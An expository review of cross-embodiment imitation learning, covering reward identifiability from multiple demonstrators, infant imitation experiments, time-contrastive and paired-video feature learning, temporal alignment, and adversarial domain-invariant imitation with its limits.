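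This works because the example sets the opponent's strength to exactly the right value, $1 - \alpha = d/2$. The general guarantee for the robust method is weaker than the bound for the standard one, since it adds a term that grows with the opponent's strength. The method is not useful for wheels and stairs, where $d/2 = 1$, because the opponent would choose every action.

The main experiments used four gridworlds, in which an agent moves in four directions over square cells, and a fifth grid whose rewards depended on the distance to coloured objects. To create a mismatch, the group replaced a fraction of normal moves with jumps to random cells. The fraction was 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20% for the expert and 0, 5 or 10% for the learner. The group also tested four opponent strengths from 0.05 to 0.2.

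As the expert's noise rose above the learner's, the standard method got steadily worse, while the robust method stayed closer to a policy trained on the true reward. When the expert had little noise, the robust method sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one, which makes sense because the opponent represents a handicap that the expert did not have. A robust version of another IRL method also beat its standard counterpart in a continuous gridworld, averaged over five runs.

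The main comparison somewhat favours the robust method because it uses whichever opponent strength performed best. In practice, a learner would need a rough estimate of the expert's dynamics to choose a good strength. The mismatches tested were also mild, with the largest possible $d$ just under 0.4. They came entirely from random noise, whereas a wheeled robot's inability to climb stairs is systematic.

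### Learning one reward from several bodies

The legged demonstrator narrowed the range of possible stair penalties because it had an option the wheeled one lacked. Several papers study when such differences between demonstrators determine the whole reward.

Amin and Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), distinguish two kinds of ambiguity about a demonstrator's reward. The first comes from how the reward is written down, since doubling every reward, for example, changes nobody's behaviour. The second remains because the learner has seen too few environments. To remove the second kind, they let the learner choose environments and watch the demonstrator in each. About $\log(d/\epsilon)$ environments suffice, where $d$ here is the number of reward values to find and $\epsilon$ is the permitted error.

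An example with ramps of adjustable length shows how so few environments can be enough. If the penalty lies between 0 and 6, the demonstrator's choice between four steps of stairs and a 7-step ramp reveals whether it is above or below 3. Each further choice can halve the range, which is less than 0.1 wide after six choices. Since a learner can rarely choose any environment it likes, Amin and Singh also give a greedy algorithm that picks the most informative ones from a restricted set. In a simple maze, it significantly outperformed methods that used demonstrations from only one environment.

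Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that two environments can be enough for a demonstrator that acts with a known amount of randomness $\lambda$. In one environment, they find that any function $v$ of the state gives a reward

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

that explains the policy $\pi$ perfectly. The function $v$ is the long-run value of each state, which behaviour does not reveal. With 100 states and four actions there are 400 unknown rewards, but the action probabilities supply only 300 independent numbers, so 100 remain free.

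A second body adds a second version of this equation with the same $r$ on the left. For example, suppose a building has two states, the foot of the stairs and the landing, and the ramp is simplified to one step. "Ramp" takes both bodies from the foot to the landing. "Climb" takes the legged body to the landing but leaves the wheeled body at the foot. From the landing, both actions lead back to the foot.

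Keep both policies as observed, and let $w$ be a change to the wheeled robot's $v$ and $u$ a change to the legged robot's. The changes are possible only if the two equations still give the same $r$ for both robots. Since "ramp" works identically for both, its equations force $w = u$. "Climb" at the foot then requires

$$w(\text{foot}) - \gamma\, w(\text{foot}) = w(\text{foot}) - \gamma\, w(\text{landing}),$$

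so $w$ has the same value in both states. The only remaining freedom is to add a constant to the reward, which changes no behaviour. If both robots had wheels, the last equation would hold for any $w$, and nothing would be gained.

Cao and colleagues call two environments "value-distinguishing" if they rule out everything but constants in this way. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this condition into a computable test. For each action $a$, they put $I - \gamma_1 T^1_a$ and $I - \gamma_2 T^2_a$ side by side to form a block, then stack the blocks for all the actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank $2|S| - 1$, where $|S|$ is the number of states.

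In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35. The test also succeeded on a 100-cell grid where moves went to a random neighbouring cell 20% of the time for one expert and 40% for the other. No number of experts is enough if the state includes something nobody can influence, such as the wind, because a bonus for windy days fits every demonstration as well as no bonus does.

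Such a bonus is harmless, though, because it doesn't change any decision. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a separate rank condition for when every reward that fits the observed experts also produces an optimal policy in a particular new environment. On a windy grid, observing four experts with different wind patterns was enough for the learner to act optimally under other patterns without identifying the full reward.

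| Result | What the reward depends on | What the demonstrators must be like | What the learner recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and Singh | State | The learner sees the same demonstrator in several suitably chosen environments | The reward, up to scale and a constant |
| Cao and colleagues | State and action | Two share a reward and a known level of randomness, but differ enough in dynamics or discount | The reward, up to a constant |
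| Rolland and colleagues | State and action | Two or more, as for Cao and colleagues | The reward up to a constant, or at least an optimal policy in a given new environment |

The results of Cao and colleagues and of Rolland and colleagues require the learner to know each demonstrator's dynamics, discount, and probability of taking every action in every state. If the dynamics are estimated, the rank test can give the wrong answer, because a tiny error can change a matrix's rank. Rolland and colleagues provide a safety margin for this case, which grows with the error in the estimates.

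Real bodies fit the assumptions less well than gridworlds do. The formula contains $\log \pi(a\mid s)$, so every action must have nonzero probability, but a competent wheeled robot never drives at the stairs. The formula also gives the wheeled robot's failed attempt to climb the same reward as the legged robot's successful one. Finally, all the demonstrators must share the same states and actions. For a hand and a gripper, someone would first have to define actions that apply to both, such as "lift one pen", which brings back the problem of choosing a correspondence.

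### Do infants make allowances for constraints?

One experiment suggests that people start to separate choices from constraints before they can talk. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2001), in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, showed infants an adult who switched on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. For one group, the adult said she was cold and used both hands to hold a blanket around herself. For the other, the blanket lay over her shoulders and her hands were free. A week later, the infants could try the lamp themselves.

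Nine of 13 infants (69%) used their heads when the adult's hands had been free, but only three of 14 (21%) did when her hands had been occupied. Gergely and colleagues explain this as the infants reasoning about the adult's constraints. If she used her head although her hands were free, she must have had a reason, so using the head might be worth trying. If her hands were occupied, she had no other option, just as the wheeled robot had to use the ramp.

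Forgetting does not easily explain the low figure, because six of the 11 infants who did not copy the head movement pointed at the adult, often smiling or giggling. But every infant in both groups also pressed the lamp by hand. Nine of the 12 who used their heads had already switched it on that way, so they did not need the head movement to get the light. Gergely and colleagues suggest that these infants may have been looking for the adult's reason for using her head, or communicating with her.

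Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, offer the simpler explanation that the strange sight of an adult wrapped in a blanket distracts infants from what she does with her head. They first reproduced the original contrast, with ten of 14 infants copying when the hands were free and four of 14 when they were not. When the adult wore the blanket throughout a five-minute warm-up, 11 of 15 infants copied her, even though her hands were just as occupied. If infants were reasoning about her constraints, copying should not have risen, since these infants had even longer to notice that she could not use her hands.

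Their other new test, in which the adult's hands were free and two red smiley faces were on the table as a distraction, was less conclusive. Eight of 15 infants copied her, a rate that did not differ significantly from that in either original condition.

Paulus, Hunnius and colleagues proposed instead that infants copy what matches their own way of moving. An infant who leans forward usually puts both hands on the table for support, as the adult did when her hands were free. In their experiment, infants also often copied the adult when her hands were on the table but occupied, with a ball under each. In a separate paper, the group proposed that imitation depends on a similar posture and an action that produces an effect. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, reply that the results in that paper have other explanations.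 Beisert and colleagues also argue that matching posture cannot explain their warm-up result, since the adult's hands were under the blanket.

In *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017) found that children copied the head movement equally often whether the adult's hands were visible or covered by a blanket. Across two studies with 63 children, 12 of 26 copied it when the hands were visible and 17 of 37 when they were covered, 46% in each case. These studies were not exact replications, because the adult did not pretend to be cold and the children waited minutes instead of a week. The paper also reports a later replication by members of the original team, which found rates of 65% and 24%, but the pattern was much weaker when the adult did not look at or speak to the infant.

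The contrast appears in several experiments, but it is poor evidence that infants reason about constraints, because the blanket changed both what the adult could do and how she looked. Comparing a robot's responses to wheeled and legged demonstrators raises the same problem. An experimenter would need to vary what the demonstrator can do while keeping its appearance fixed.

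## Learning shared features from synchronised or paired recordings

The guarantees for learning one reward from several demonstrators assume that the demonstrators share the same states, so the learner can tell when two of them are in the same situation. A robot that learns from video has to work this out from images. This is easiest when somebody can record or label the matching moments. A network can then learn features that agree at those moments, and the robot can use them to compare its own camera images with the demonstration.

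### Pulling simultaneous views together

Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, filmed people pouring liquid into cups with two phones at once. One phone showed the pourer's own view, while the other moved freely around the scene, and an ordinary app kept the two recordings synchronised. Training repeats these steps:

1. Pick a frame from one phone, called the anchor $a$.
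2. Take the frame that the other phone recorded at the same instant, called the positive $p$.
3. Take a frame from a nearby but different time in the same sequence, called the negative $n$.
4. Compute the embedding $f$ of each frame, and adjust the network so that the anchor lies closer to the positive than to the negative.

The triplet loss measures how far the network is from achieving this:

$$\max\left(\lVert f(a)-f(p)\rVert^2 - \lVert f(a)-f(n)\rVert^2 + m,\; 0\right).$$

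The margin $m$, which was 0.2 in these experiments, is how much closer the positive has to be.

The real embeddings had 32 numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the anchor is at $(0, 0)$, the positive at $(0.3, 0.4)$ and the negative at $(0.4, 0.2)$. The squared distances from the anchor are 0.25 and 0.20, so with a margin of 0.2 the loss is $0.25 - 0.20 + 0.2 = 0.25$. If training moves the positive to $(0.1, 0.2)$ and the negative to $(0.5, 0.2)$, the squared distances become 0.05 and 0.29. The sum is then −0.04, so the loss is zero and this triplet stops changing the network.

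The choice of frames determines what the network learns. The anchor and the positive may have different backgrounds, angles and lighting, so the network cannot rely on these to match them. The anchor and the negative look almost the same and differ mainly in how far the pour has progressed. To separate them, the network must detect features such as the tilt of the bottle and the level in the cup.

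To test this, the group took each frame of one pouring video and found the frame with the nearest embedding in another. The match was off by an average of 18.8% of the segment's length, compared with 28.1% for a random frame and 25.8% for a version trained on one camera at a time. When the group also checked five properties, such as whether liquid was flowing, the error was 21.4%, compared with 51.9% for features from a standard image classifier.

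No triplet pairs a person with a robot. The synchronised recordings provide matches across viewpoints, so any match across bodies must come from using one network for both. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that objects with similar functions align naturally in the embedding. They also found that the network matched human and robot pouring well only when its training data included clips of robot arms.

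### Following a demonstration frame by frame

Let $v_t$ be the embedding of frame $t$ of the demonstration, and $w_t$ the embedding of the robot's camera image at step $t$. The reward is

$$R(v_t, w_t) = -\alpha\lVert w_t - v_t\rVert^2 - \beta\sqrt{\gamma + \lVert w_t - v_t\rVert^2},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights and $\gamma$ is a small constant. The first term gives strong guidance when the robot is far from the demonstration, and the second keeps pushing for precision when it is close. This reward scores how well the robot tracks one particular video, so it does not define pouring in a way that works without the video.

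For the main experiment, the group trained the network on about an hour of video: 20 minutes of people pouring, 20 of people handling cups and bottles in other ways, and 20 of robot arms handling cups. A seven-joint KUKA arm then had to pour beads after seeing one video of a person pouring liquid. It made ten attempts per round of learning, and the group weighed the beads that landed in the target cup. After ten rounds, or about 100 attempts, the arm poured consistently well. With a different demonstration, this took 20 rounds. Rewards based on single-camera training or on the standard image features failed. The group had set the arm to explore more with its wrist, which does most of the pouring, but did so for every reward it compared.

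A simulated arm learned to move plates between dish racks using the same kind of reward, again in ten rounds of ten attempts. Here the demonstrator controlled a free-floating gripper in virtual reality, so the two bodies differed less.

### Copying a pose directly

The same embedding can produce a policy without any reward. Sermanet and colleagues trained a network on synchronised video of people and of a Fetch robot moving. They added a small decoder that predicts the robot's joint positions from an image of the robot. Since the embedding places similar human and robot poses close together, the decoder can also take images of people, and its output can drive the robot.

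For comparison, the group collected paired data by asking people to copy the robot's poses while the robot recorded its joint positions. This took a lot of work and produced 40 minutes of training data. The errors below are percentages of each joint's range.

| Training data | Joint error |
|---|---|
| None (random possible joints) | 42.4% |
| The robot's images of itself | 38.8% |
| People copying the robot | 33.4% |
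| Synchronised video and the robot's images of itself | 32.1% |
| All three | 29.5% |

Synchronised video without human labels therefore did slightly better than the paired data alone. The robot learned to lower its torso when a person crouched, although its torso moves on a single sliding joint. But an error of 32.1% is not very far below random, partly because people disagree about how to copy a robot, which makes the reference unreliable. For one shoulder joint, the version without human labels did worse than random.

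Pulling views together can also lose information when the cameras see different things. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Masked World Models for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, point out that the method assumes all viewpoints share similar information. A wrist camera may show the fingers touching a pen while the arm hides them from the front camera. Training a network to give both images the same embedding encourages it to discard the contact. Seo and colleagues instead hide one camera's images and train a network to reconstruct them from the others, which keeps details that only one camera can see. Their method outperformed time-contrastive networks on simulated manipulation tasks.

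### Pairing two robots through tasks they both know

Synchronised cameras pair views of a single event, so they cannot pair the states of two robots that each perform a task separately. *Learning Invariant Feature Spaces to Transfer Skills with Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Devin and colleagues, 2017) pairs states from "proxy" tasks that both robots have already learned. If the robots work at about the same rate, their states at step 10 of a proxy task should roughly correspond.

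One network, $f$, embeds the demonstrator's joint angles and velocities $s_S$, and another, $g$, embeds the learner's state $s_T$. For each pair, training minimizes

$$\lVert f(s_S)-g(s_T)\rVert + \lVert s_S - D_S(f(s_S))\rVert + \lVert s_T - D_T(g(s_T))\rVert.$$

The first term makes the embeddings of paired states agree, but on its own it would allow both networks to output zero for everything. The other two terms prevent this by requiring the decoders $D_S$ and $D_T$ to recover each robot's state from its embedding. The embeddings should then have in common whatever the two bodies share, such as the position of the hand.

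To teach a new task, the method adds $-\alpha\lVert f(s_S^{(t)})-g(s_T^{(t)})\rVert$ to the learner's own task reward at each step $t$. (The paper prints this without the minus sign, which would reward the learner for moving away from the demonstrator.)

In simulation, a four-link arm learned from a three-link arm how to reach through a gap and press a button. The learner's own reward depended only on how far the button had moved, so it didn't guide the arm to the button. The learner never succeeded in 75 rounds of training without transfer from the three-link arm, but it succeeded almost every time after seven rounds with it. Features learned from three proxy tasks worked better than features learned from any one of them. The method also helped an arm driven by tendons learn from one with motors in its joints, even though the two arms' states are in different units. Predicting the learner's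 full state from the demonstrator's worked less well, probably because parts of one body's state have no counterpart in the other.

### Translating a demonstration into the learner's scene

*Imitation from Observation* (Liu, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) uses pairs of videos to predict what a demonstration would look like in another setting, or "context". The videos show the same task with different camera positions, backgrounds and object positions. The network receives frame $t$ of one video and the first frame of a second, and learns to produce frame $t$ of the second. Its training error has three parts: the error in the predicted image, the error in reconstructing a real image from its features, and the distance between the translated features and the features of the real target frame. The last part matters because the reward compares translated features with features of real frames.

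The network then takes the robot's starting view and translates every demonstration into it. The reward at step $t$ is the negative squared distance between the features of the robot's current view and the average of the translated features for that step. In simulation, the reward also includes a small term that compares the images themselves.

The method learned all four simulated tasks: reaching, pushing, sweeping and striking a ball. Stadie and colleagues' adversarial method had learned reasonable policies on their own simpler tasks but had a success rate of zero on these. On a real Sawyer arm, the method learned from 60 videos to ladle almonds into a pan, and on average 66% of the almonds landed in the pan. A reward for matching recorded joint angles generally failed, because the arm could turn the ladle on the way and drop the almonds too early.

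Liu and colleagues used human demonstrators, but avoided most of the difference between human and robot by having both use the same tool and cropping the videos around the relevant parts of the scene. They leave systematic differences in embodiment to other work, so their results are evidence about imitation across viewpoints and scenes rather than across bodies.

### When the two bodies keep different time

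All three rewards compare step $t$ of the learner with step $t$ of the demonstration, which can go wrong even if the embedding is perfect. Suppose an arm has to fetch a hook two positions to its left and take it to a cup two positions to the right of where the arm started. The demonstrator moves two positions per step, the learner moves only one, and the embedding encodes position.

| Step | Demonstrator | Learner that fetches the hook | Learner that turns back |
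|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 (takes hook) | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 (takes hook) | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total squared error | | 19 | 2 |

Reinforcement learning would favour the learner that turns back without the hook. An embedding that encodes the hook would reverse this preference only if the missing hook added more than 3.4 to the squared error at every step. A learner faster than the demonstrator instead loses reward by finishing early.

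Dynamic time warping is the usual way to align recordings that move at different speeds. It finds the match between two sequences with the smallest total difference between matched frames, keeping the frames in order but letting several frames of one match a single frame of the other. Gupta and colleagues learned features from pairs matched by time step, used dynamic time warping on those features to match the sequences again, and repeated the process. This did not improve the results for the arm with tendons, probably because the two arms' movements were already well aligned.

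*Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that time warping, when used as a reward, doesn't limit how many of the learner's frames can match one subgoal. A learner can reach the second of several subgoals, stay there without penalty until the last few frames, and score as well as one that finishes. Optimal transport, another common way to match frames, ignores their order, so visiting the subgoals in reverse order can score as well as visiting them in the correct order.

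Their alternative, ORCA, rewards the learner for covering all the demonstration's frames in order, at any speed. Let $q_j(t)$ be a score between 0 and 1 for how closely the learner's image at step $t$ matches frame $j$. The coverage of the first $j$ frames by that step is

$$c_j(t) = \max\big(q_j(t)\,c_{j-1}(t),\; c_j(t-1)\big),$$

so the learner either keeps the coverage it had or improves it by matching frame $j$ after the earlier ones. The reward is the coverage of all frames but the last, multiplied by the current match to the last. A learner that skips the hook gets a low score at every later step.

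Huey and colleagues tested this on ten simulated manipulation tasks, using demonstrations in which most of the movement ran five to ten times too fast. Agents trained with ORCA earned 50% of the expert's return on average, compared with 11% when matching only frames at similar relative times, 4% with optimal transport and 1% with time warping. The videos came from the same kind of robot as the learner, so the test isolates timing from other differences between bodies. ORCA would still struggle with the pens, because the hand's video contains frames of five pens in one grasp. The gripper can never match those frames, and one very low score pulls down the whole product.

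Neither time warping nor ORCA accommodates a robot that does the steps in a different order from the demonstrator. If a person clears the plates before the cups, the robot loses reward for starting with the cups, even if that is easier for it. Zakka and colleagues criticize time-indexed rewards for requiring the robot to match the demonstrator's speed and order. They instead base the reward on the distance to the finished state, measured in an embedding trained with temporal cycle-consistency, which needs no frame pairs.

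Timing differs greatly in real paired data. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Level Temporal Alignment for Human-to-Robot Visual Adaptation*, examined 63,830 pairs of human and robot videos covering 145 tasks. The robot took longer in 90.1% of them, with a median of 2.12 times the human's time. Stretching the videos to equal length would not align them, because on average the person started acting 31.7% of the way through the video and the robot 2.6%.

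Zhang and colleagues train features on these pairs by combining visual similarity with the mild assumptions that matching frames occur at roughly similar relative positions in the two videos and in the same order. Given a human frame from a held-out pair, their best network found a robot frame from the same stage of the task only 43% of the time, though this was better than the 22% for an earlier method that aligned whole videos. Policies using the new features also succeeded more often, although opening a lid accounted for much of the gain on the least familiar simulated tasks.

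### What the recordings cost and who still uses them

Filming one event with several cameras takes little effort. Sermanet and colleagues needed two people with phones, though they note that most existing video, including online video, has only one view. They also trained a separate network for each task. Recording several views takes even less extra effort in a robot laboratory. *Multi-Camera View Scaling for Data-Efficient Robot Imitation Learning* (2026) treats each camera's recording of a robot demonstration as an additional demonstration, so the robot has to perform the task only once to produce several. *Beyond Viewpoint Generalization* (2026) reports that training on synchronised views helps even when the robot later works from one fixed camera.

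Newer models also use synchronised views without requiring their features to match. *MVG-WAM* (2026) combines images from a scene camera and wrist cameras by modelling how each view relates geometrically to the same physical scene. Some datasets pair first-person video from a head-mounted camera with synchronised third-person video from external cameras.

Paired recordings of different bodies take more work to collect because someone has to stage the task twice. *The Imitator Game* (2026) provides more than 20,000 paired human and robot episodes, which match in task, objects and setting but not necessarily in timing. *UMI-Bridge* (2026) reduces the need for robot recordings by pairing first-person video of bare hands with recordings from a hand-held gripper, which include actions. It uses 135 hours of gripper recordings and fewer than ten hours of robot demonstrations.

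*Entangle* (2026) generates about 16,000 of its 21,300 pairs by using a video model to produce a human hand performing a recorded robot movement. This solves the timing problem, but the hand follows the gripper's path. If the gripper carries five pens over one by one, the generated hand does too, so such pairs cannot teach a network that scooping up all five at once corresponds to five separate trips.

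## Hiding the difference between domains with adversarial training

Paired methods need someone to record or generate matching moments. Stadie and colleagues avoid this by training a network to extract features that show whether behaviour is expert but not which domain the image comes from.

The approach starts from GAIL, in which the learner earns reward by fooling a classifier that tries to tell it from the expert. When the two are in different domains, the classifier can easily tell them apart. In the simulated reaching task, for example, moving the camera turned about 30% of a mostly grey background black. A classifier can use the background and ignore what the arm does. The arm can't change the background, so no movement would then improve the learner's reward.

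### Two classifiers that share their features

The network has three parts. A feature extractor $D_F$ turns the image at step $i$ into features $\sigma_i = D_F(o_i)$. From these, a behaviour classifier $D_R$ predicts the label $c_i$ (expert or non-expert), and a domain classifier $D_D$ predicts the label $d_i$ (the demonstrator's domain or the learner's). The full objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\min_{D_R,\,D_D,\,D_F}\;\sum_i CE\big(D_R(\sigma_i,\sigma_{i+4}),\,c_i\big)+\lambda\,CE\big(D_D(\mathcal{G}(\sigma_i)),\,d_i\big).$$

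The cross-entropy $CE$ is low when a classifier gives the correct label a high probability. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is trained against the behaviour classifier, as in GAIL.

$\mathcal{G}$ is a gradient-reversal layer. It passes features to the domain classifier unchanged, but flips the sign of the gradients sent back to the extractor. Training therefore makes the classifier better at recognising the domain, while making the extractor produce features whose domain is harder to recognise.

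The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reversal. Suppose one number in the extractor controls its sensitivity to colour, and raising that number lowers the behaviour error at a rate of 0.1 and the domain error at a rate of 0.3. With the reversal, the combined slope is $-0.1 + 0.3\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the slope is 0.2, so training lowers the sensitivity and the network discards colour. At $\lambda = 0.2$ the slope is −0.04, and the network keeps using colour. In the experiments, a low $\lambda$ slowed learning and left features that still revealed the domain, while a high $\lambda$ destroyed information so quickly that the network couldn't recover an accurate reward.

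Training repeats these steps:

1. Sample expert and non-expert clips from the demonstrator's domain, and record clips of the learner's current policy.
2. Update the extractor and both classifiers.
3. Run the learner again, and reward each step with the behaviour classifier's probability that an expert produced it.
4. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning on that reward.

The behaviour classifier takes two frames, four steps apart, because one image may not show whether the behaviour is good. A point far from its target could be following a bad policy or could have started far away. If the frames are too close together, little changes between them. If they are too far apart, the change is hard to connect to the agent's actions, and the learner did worse than with single images. No single gap was best for every task, but four steps worked well on all three.

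### Why the method needs failed demonstrations

Suppose the training data contain 100 clips of an expert and 100 clips of a learner that has not yet learned anything.

| | Succeeds | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator's domain | 100 | 0 |
| Learner's domain | 0 | 100 |

Domain and success are now the same label, so the behaviour classifier's corrections train the extractor to keep whatever separates the two groups, while the domain classifier's corrections train it to remove the same information. Depending on $\lambda$, the extractor either keeps the background, which then determines the reward, or removes the evidence of success along with the background.

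Stadie and colleagues therefore also collect non-expert behaviour in the demonstrator's domain. Adding 100 such clips raises the top right cell from 0 to 100. The background is the same across the top row, so the behaviour classifier has to use something else to separate success from failure.

This takes less work than pairing frames, but someone still has to record the failures. Burnwal and colleagues say that third-person imitation typically requires extra recordings from both agents. In the pen example, a person could wave a hand around the table without picking anything up.

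### What the three experiments found

On the point, reaching and pendulum tasks, training was unstable at first but settled over several rounds. Stadie and colleagues attribute the instability to the domain classifier disrupting the reward. First-person imitation did better, as expected on an easier problem, but third-person imitation stayed competitive. Removing the domain classifier hurt performance badly on all three tasks, while removing the second frame made only a marginal difference.

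On the point task, the final reward fell roughly linearly as the angle between the views grew. The reaching task gave more erratic results. In a later comparison, the method succeeded with views 30 degrees apart and failed at 180. On the pendulum task, the method failed if the camera moved at all. The pendulum images contain no target, and Stadie and colleagues found that without one, the domain-invariant features held too little information. So the pendulum result covers only a change of colour, and the evidence that the method works with a new viewpoint comes from two very simple tasks.

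### When the features match too well

The pendulum failure is an example of over-invariance, where removing the differences between domains also removes or scrambles what the learner needs. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example of the scrambling. In one domain, inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 for inputs above −0.5. In the other, they are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 for inputs below 1.5. A rule that assigns the label 1 only to inputs between −0.5 and 1.5 is correct in both domains.

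Adding 1 to every input in the first domain and subtracting 1 from every input in the second leaves both sets spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no domain classifier could separate them. But the two domains now need opposite labels at every point, so at each point any rule is wrong in exactly one domain.

Two cameras that face each other across a table can produce the same problem. A cup on the left of one image is on the right of the other. If cups appear equally often on both sides, the two sets of images have the same distribution of cup positions, and a robot that matches the left of one image to the left of the other will reach the wrong way.

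Information can also disappear altogether. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, a classifier that uses them must call the same share of clips successful in both. With half the demonstrator's clips successful and none of the learner's, as in the table after adding failures, the two error rates must sum to at least 50%. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general limit,

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(d_{JS}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S, Z_T)\big)^2,$$

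where $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are the error rates in the two domains. The Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{JS}$ runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. The first distance compares the true labels $Y$ and the second compares the features $Z$, and the limit applies when the first is at least as large as the second. Making the features more alike shrinks the second distance and so raises the minimum error. The formula is loose (for the clips above it gives only 0.16), but it covers any method that learns invariant features. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls such methods "fundamentally flawed" when the label distributions differ.

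In imitation, those distributions differ most at the start of training, when the learner nearly always fails. The conflict should ease as the learner improves, which fits the early instability that Stadie and colleagues saw. Their method also avoids the worst case because it penalises domain information with a fixed weight rather than forcing it to zero.

The damage can show up in practice. When Zhao and colleagues trained classifiers to transfer from one set of handwritten or printed digits to another, accuracy on the new set rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the original set kept rising. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives examples in which training on the original domain alone works better than learning invariant features.

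### Keeping the domain information somewhere else

One remedy is to store the domain information separately. *Self-Supervised Disentangled Representation Learning for Third-Person Imitation Learning* (2021) splits the features of each image into a state part and a viewpoint part. Training includes swapping parts between representations and reconstructing the images, so the network can't discard the viewpoint. The learner then imitates using only the state part. In *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning with Visual Observation*, Choi, Chae and colleagues (2023) also combine two kinds of feature extraction with image reconstruction, and report better results than earlier methods.

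A policy may also need to know which domain it is in, because the right action can depend on the domain. Lei, Liu and colleagues trained policies on about 3,000 simulated demonstrations and 50 real ones per task in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026). They compared the following versions on three real tasks, with 30 attempts at each. The averages use the best mix of simulated and real data for each task.

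| Training | Average successes out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Real data only | 8.6 |
| Both kinds of data | 15.3 |
| Both, with adversarial alignment | 14.3 |
| Both, with a label for the domain | 15.3 |
| Both, with alignment and the label | 18.6 |
| The same, averaging predictions made with and without the label | 21 |

Adversarial alignment alone was no help here, but it did help once the policy could still tell simulation from reality. Pushing the two domains' features apart also lowered success in simulation, from 52% to 47%, so some alignment is useful. (It can appear without a special loss, as *BEACON* (2026) also found.)

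Their experiments also included two simulated environments whose objects differed in mass, friction and size. Surprisingly, policies did worse on two of the three tasks when these environments looked alike than when they looked different. The visible difference apparently helped the policy infer which physics applied. These experiments all used the same robot, but telling the domains apart should matter even more for a policy that controls both a hand and a gripper.

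### Limiting domain information instead of removing it

*Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints* (Cetin and Celiktutan, 2021) keeps the adversarial reward but relaxes the requirement that features be invariant to the domain. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one variable reveals about another. If half the images come from each domain, a feature that always identifies the domain has 1 bit of mutual information with it.

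Their toy example has 12 expert images and 12 learner images. The agent is at its target in eight of the expert images and two of the learner images, so an image showing the agent at the target comes from the expert 80% of the time, compared with 29% for any other image. Knowing whether the agent is at the target gives about 0.2 bits of information about the domain, so a limit of zero would exclude the one feature that matters. A limit just under 1 bit allows that feature and excludes only those that identify the domain perfectly.

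That leaves room for a lot of irrelevant domain information, so they also record both agents moving randomly, without attempting the task, and require the features to carry almost no domain information on that data. The program adjusts the penalties during training to keep the features within both limits, instead of using a fixed $\lambda$. It also estimates the information with two networks and uses the higher estimate, because a single network might miss some of the domain information.

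The table gives scores on simulated tasks where both the body and its appearance changed. The hopper, for instance, gained an extra joint in its thigh. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 1 to the expert's performance.

| Task | Stadie and colleagues' original program | Their domain classifier in the new model | Mutual-information limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
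| Pendulum | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Hopper | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Half-cheetah (running) | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Pushing an object | −0.02 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Striking a ball | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.92 |

The middle column is the fairer comparison, since the original program also used a different network and learning algorithm. The new limits still give better results on every task. But each score is the best performance up to that point in training, so a later decline would not show.

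Tightening the main limit from 0.99 to 0.01 bits cut the reaching score from 0.86 to 0.58 and the pendulum score from 0.92 to 0.63, which supports the case against strict invariance. Dropping the random recordings also cut the reaching score to 0.58, but barely affected the pendulum. Those recordings help only if random movement makes about the same progress in both domains. For example, a hand moving randomly might knock more pens into a cup than a gripper moving randomly, and the tight limit would then remove some information about the pens.

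### Aligning features together with actions

The scrambling in Zhao and colleagues' example happens because only the inputs have to match. *EgoBridge* (Punamiya, Patel and colleagues, 2025) matches features and actions jointly. It clones behaviour from human and robot demonstrations at once, without an adversary or a reward, and adds a loss that brings the features of similar movements closer together.

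The human demonstrators wear camera glasses that also record hand positions, and the robot carries the same glasses. This puts human and robot movements in a common format. For each robot clip $j$ in a batch, the program uses dynamic time warping to find the human clip with the most similar movement. It then sets the cost of matching human clip $i$ to robot clip $j$ as

$$C_{ij} = \begin{cases} \kappa\, D_{ij} & \text{if } i \text{ is the most similar human clip to } j,\\ D_{ij} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

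where $D_{ij}$ is the squared distance between their features and $\kappa$ is a small positive number. Optimal transport spreads matches over the whole batch at the lowest total cost, so it favours the discounted pairs. Training then changes the features to reduce that cost.

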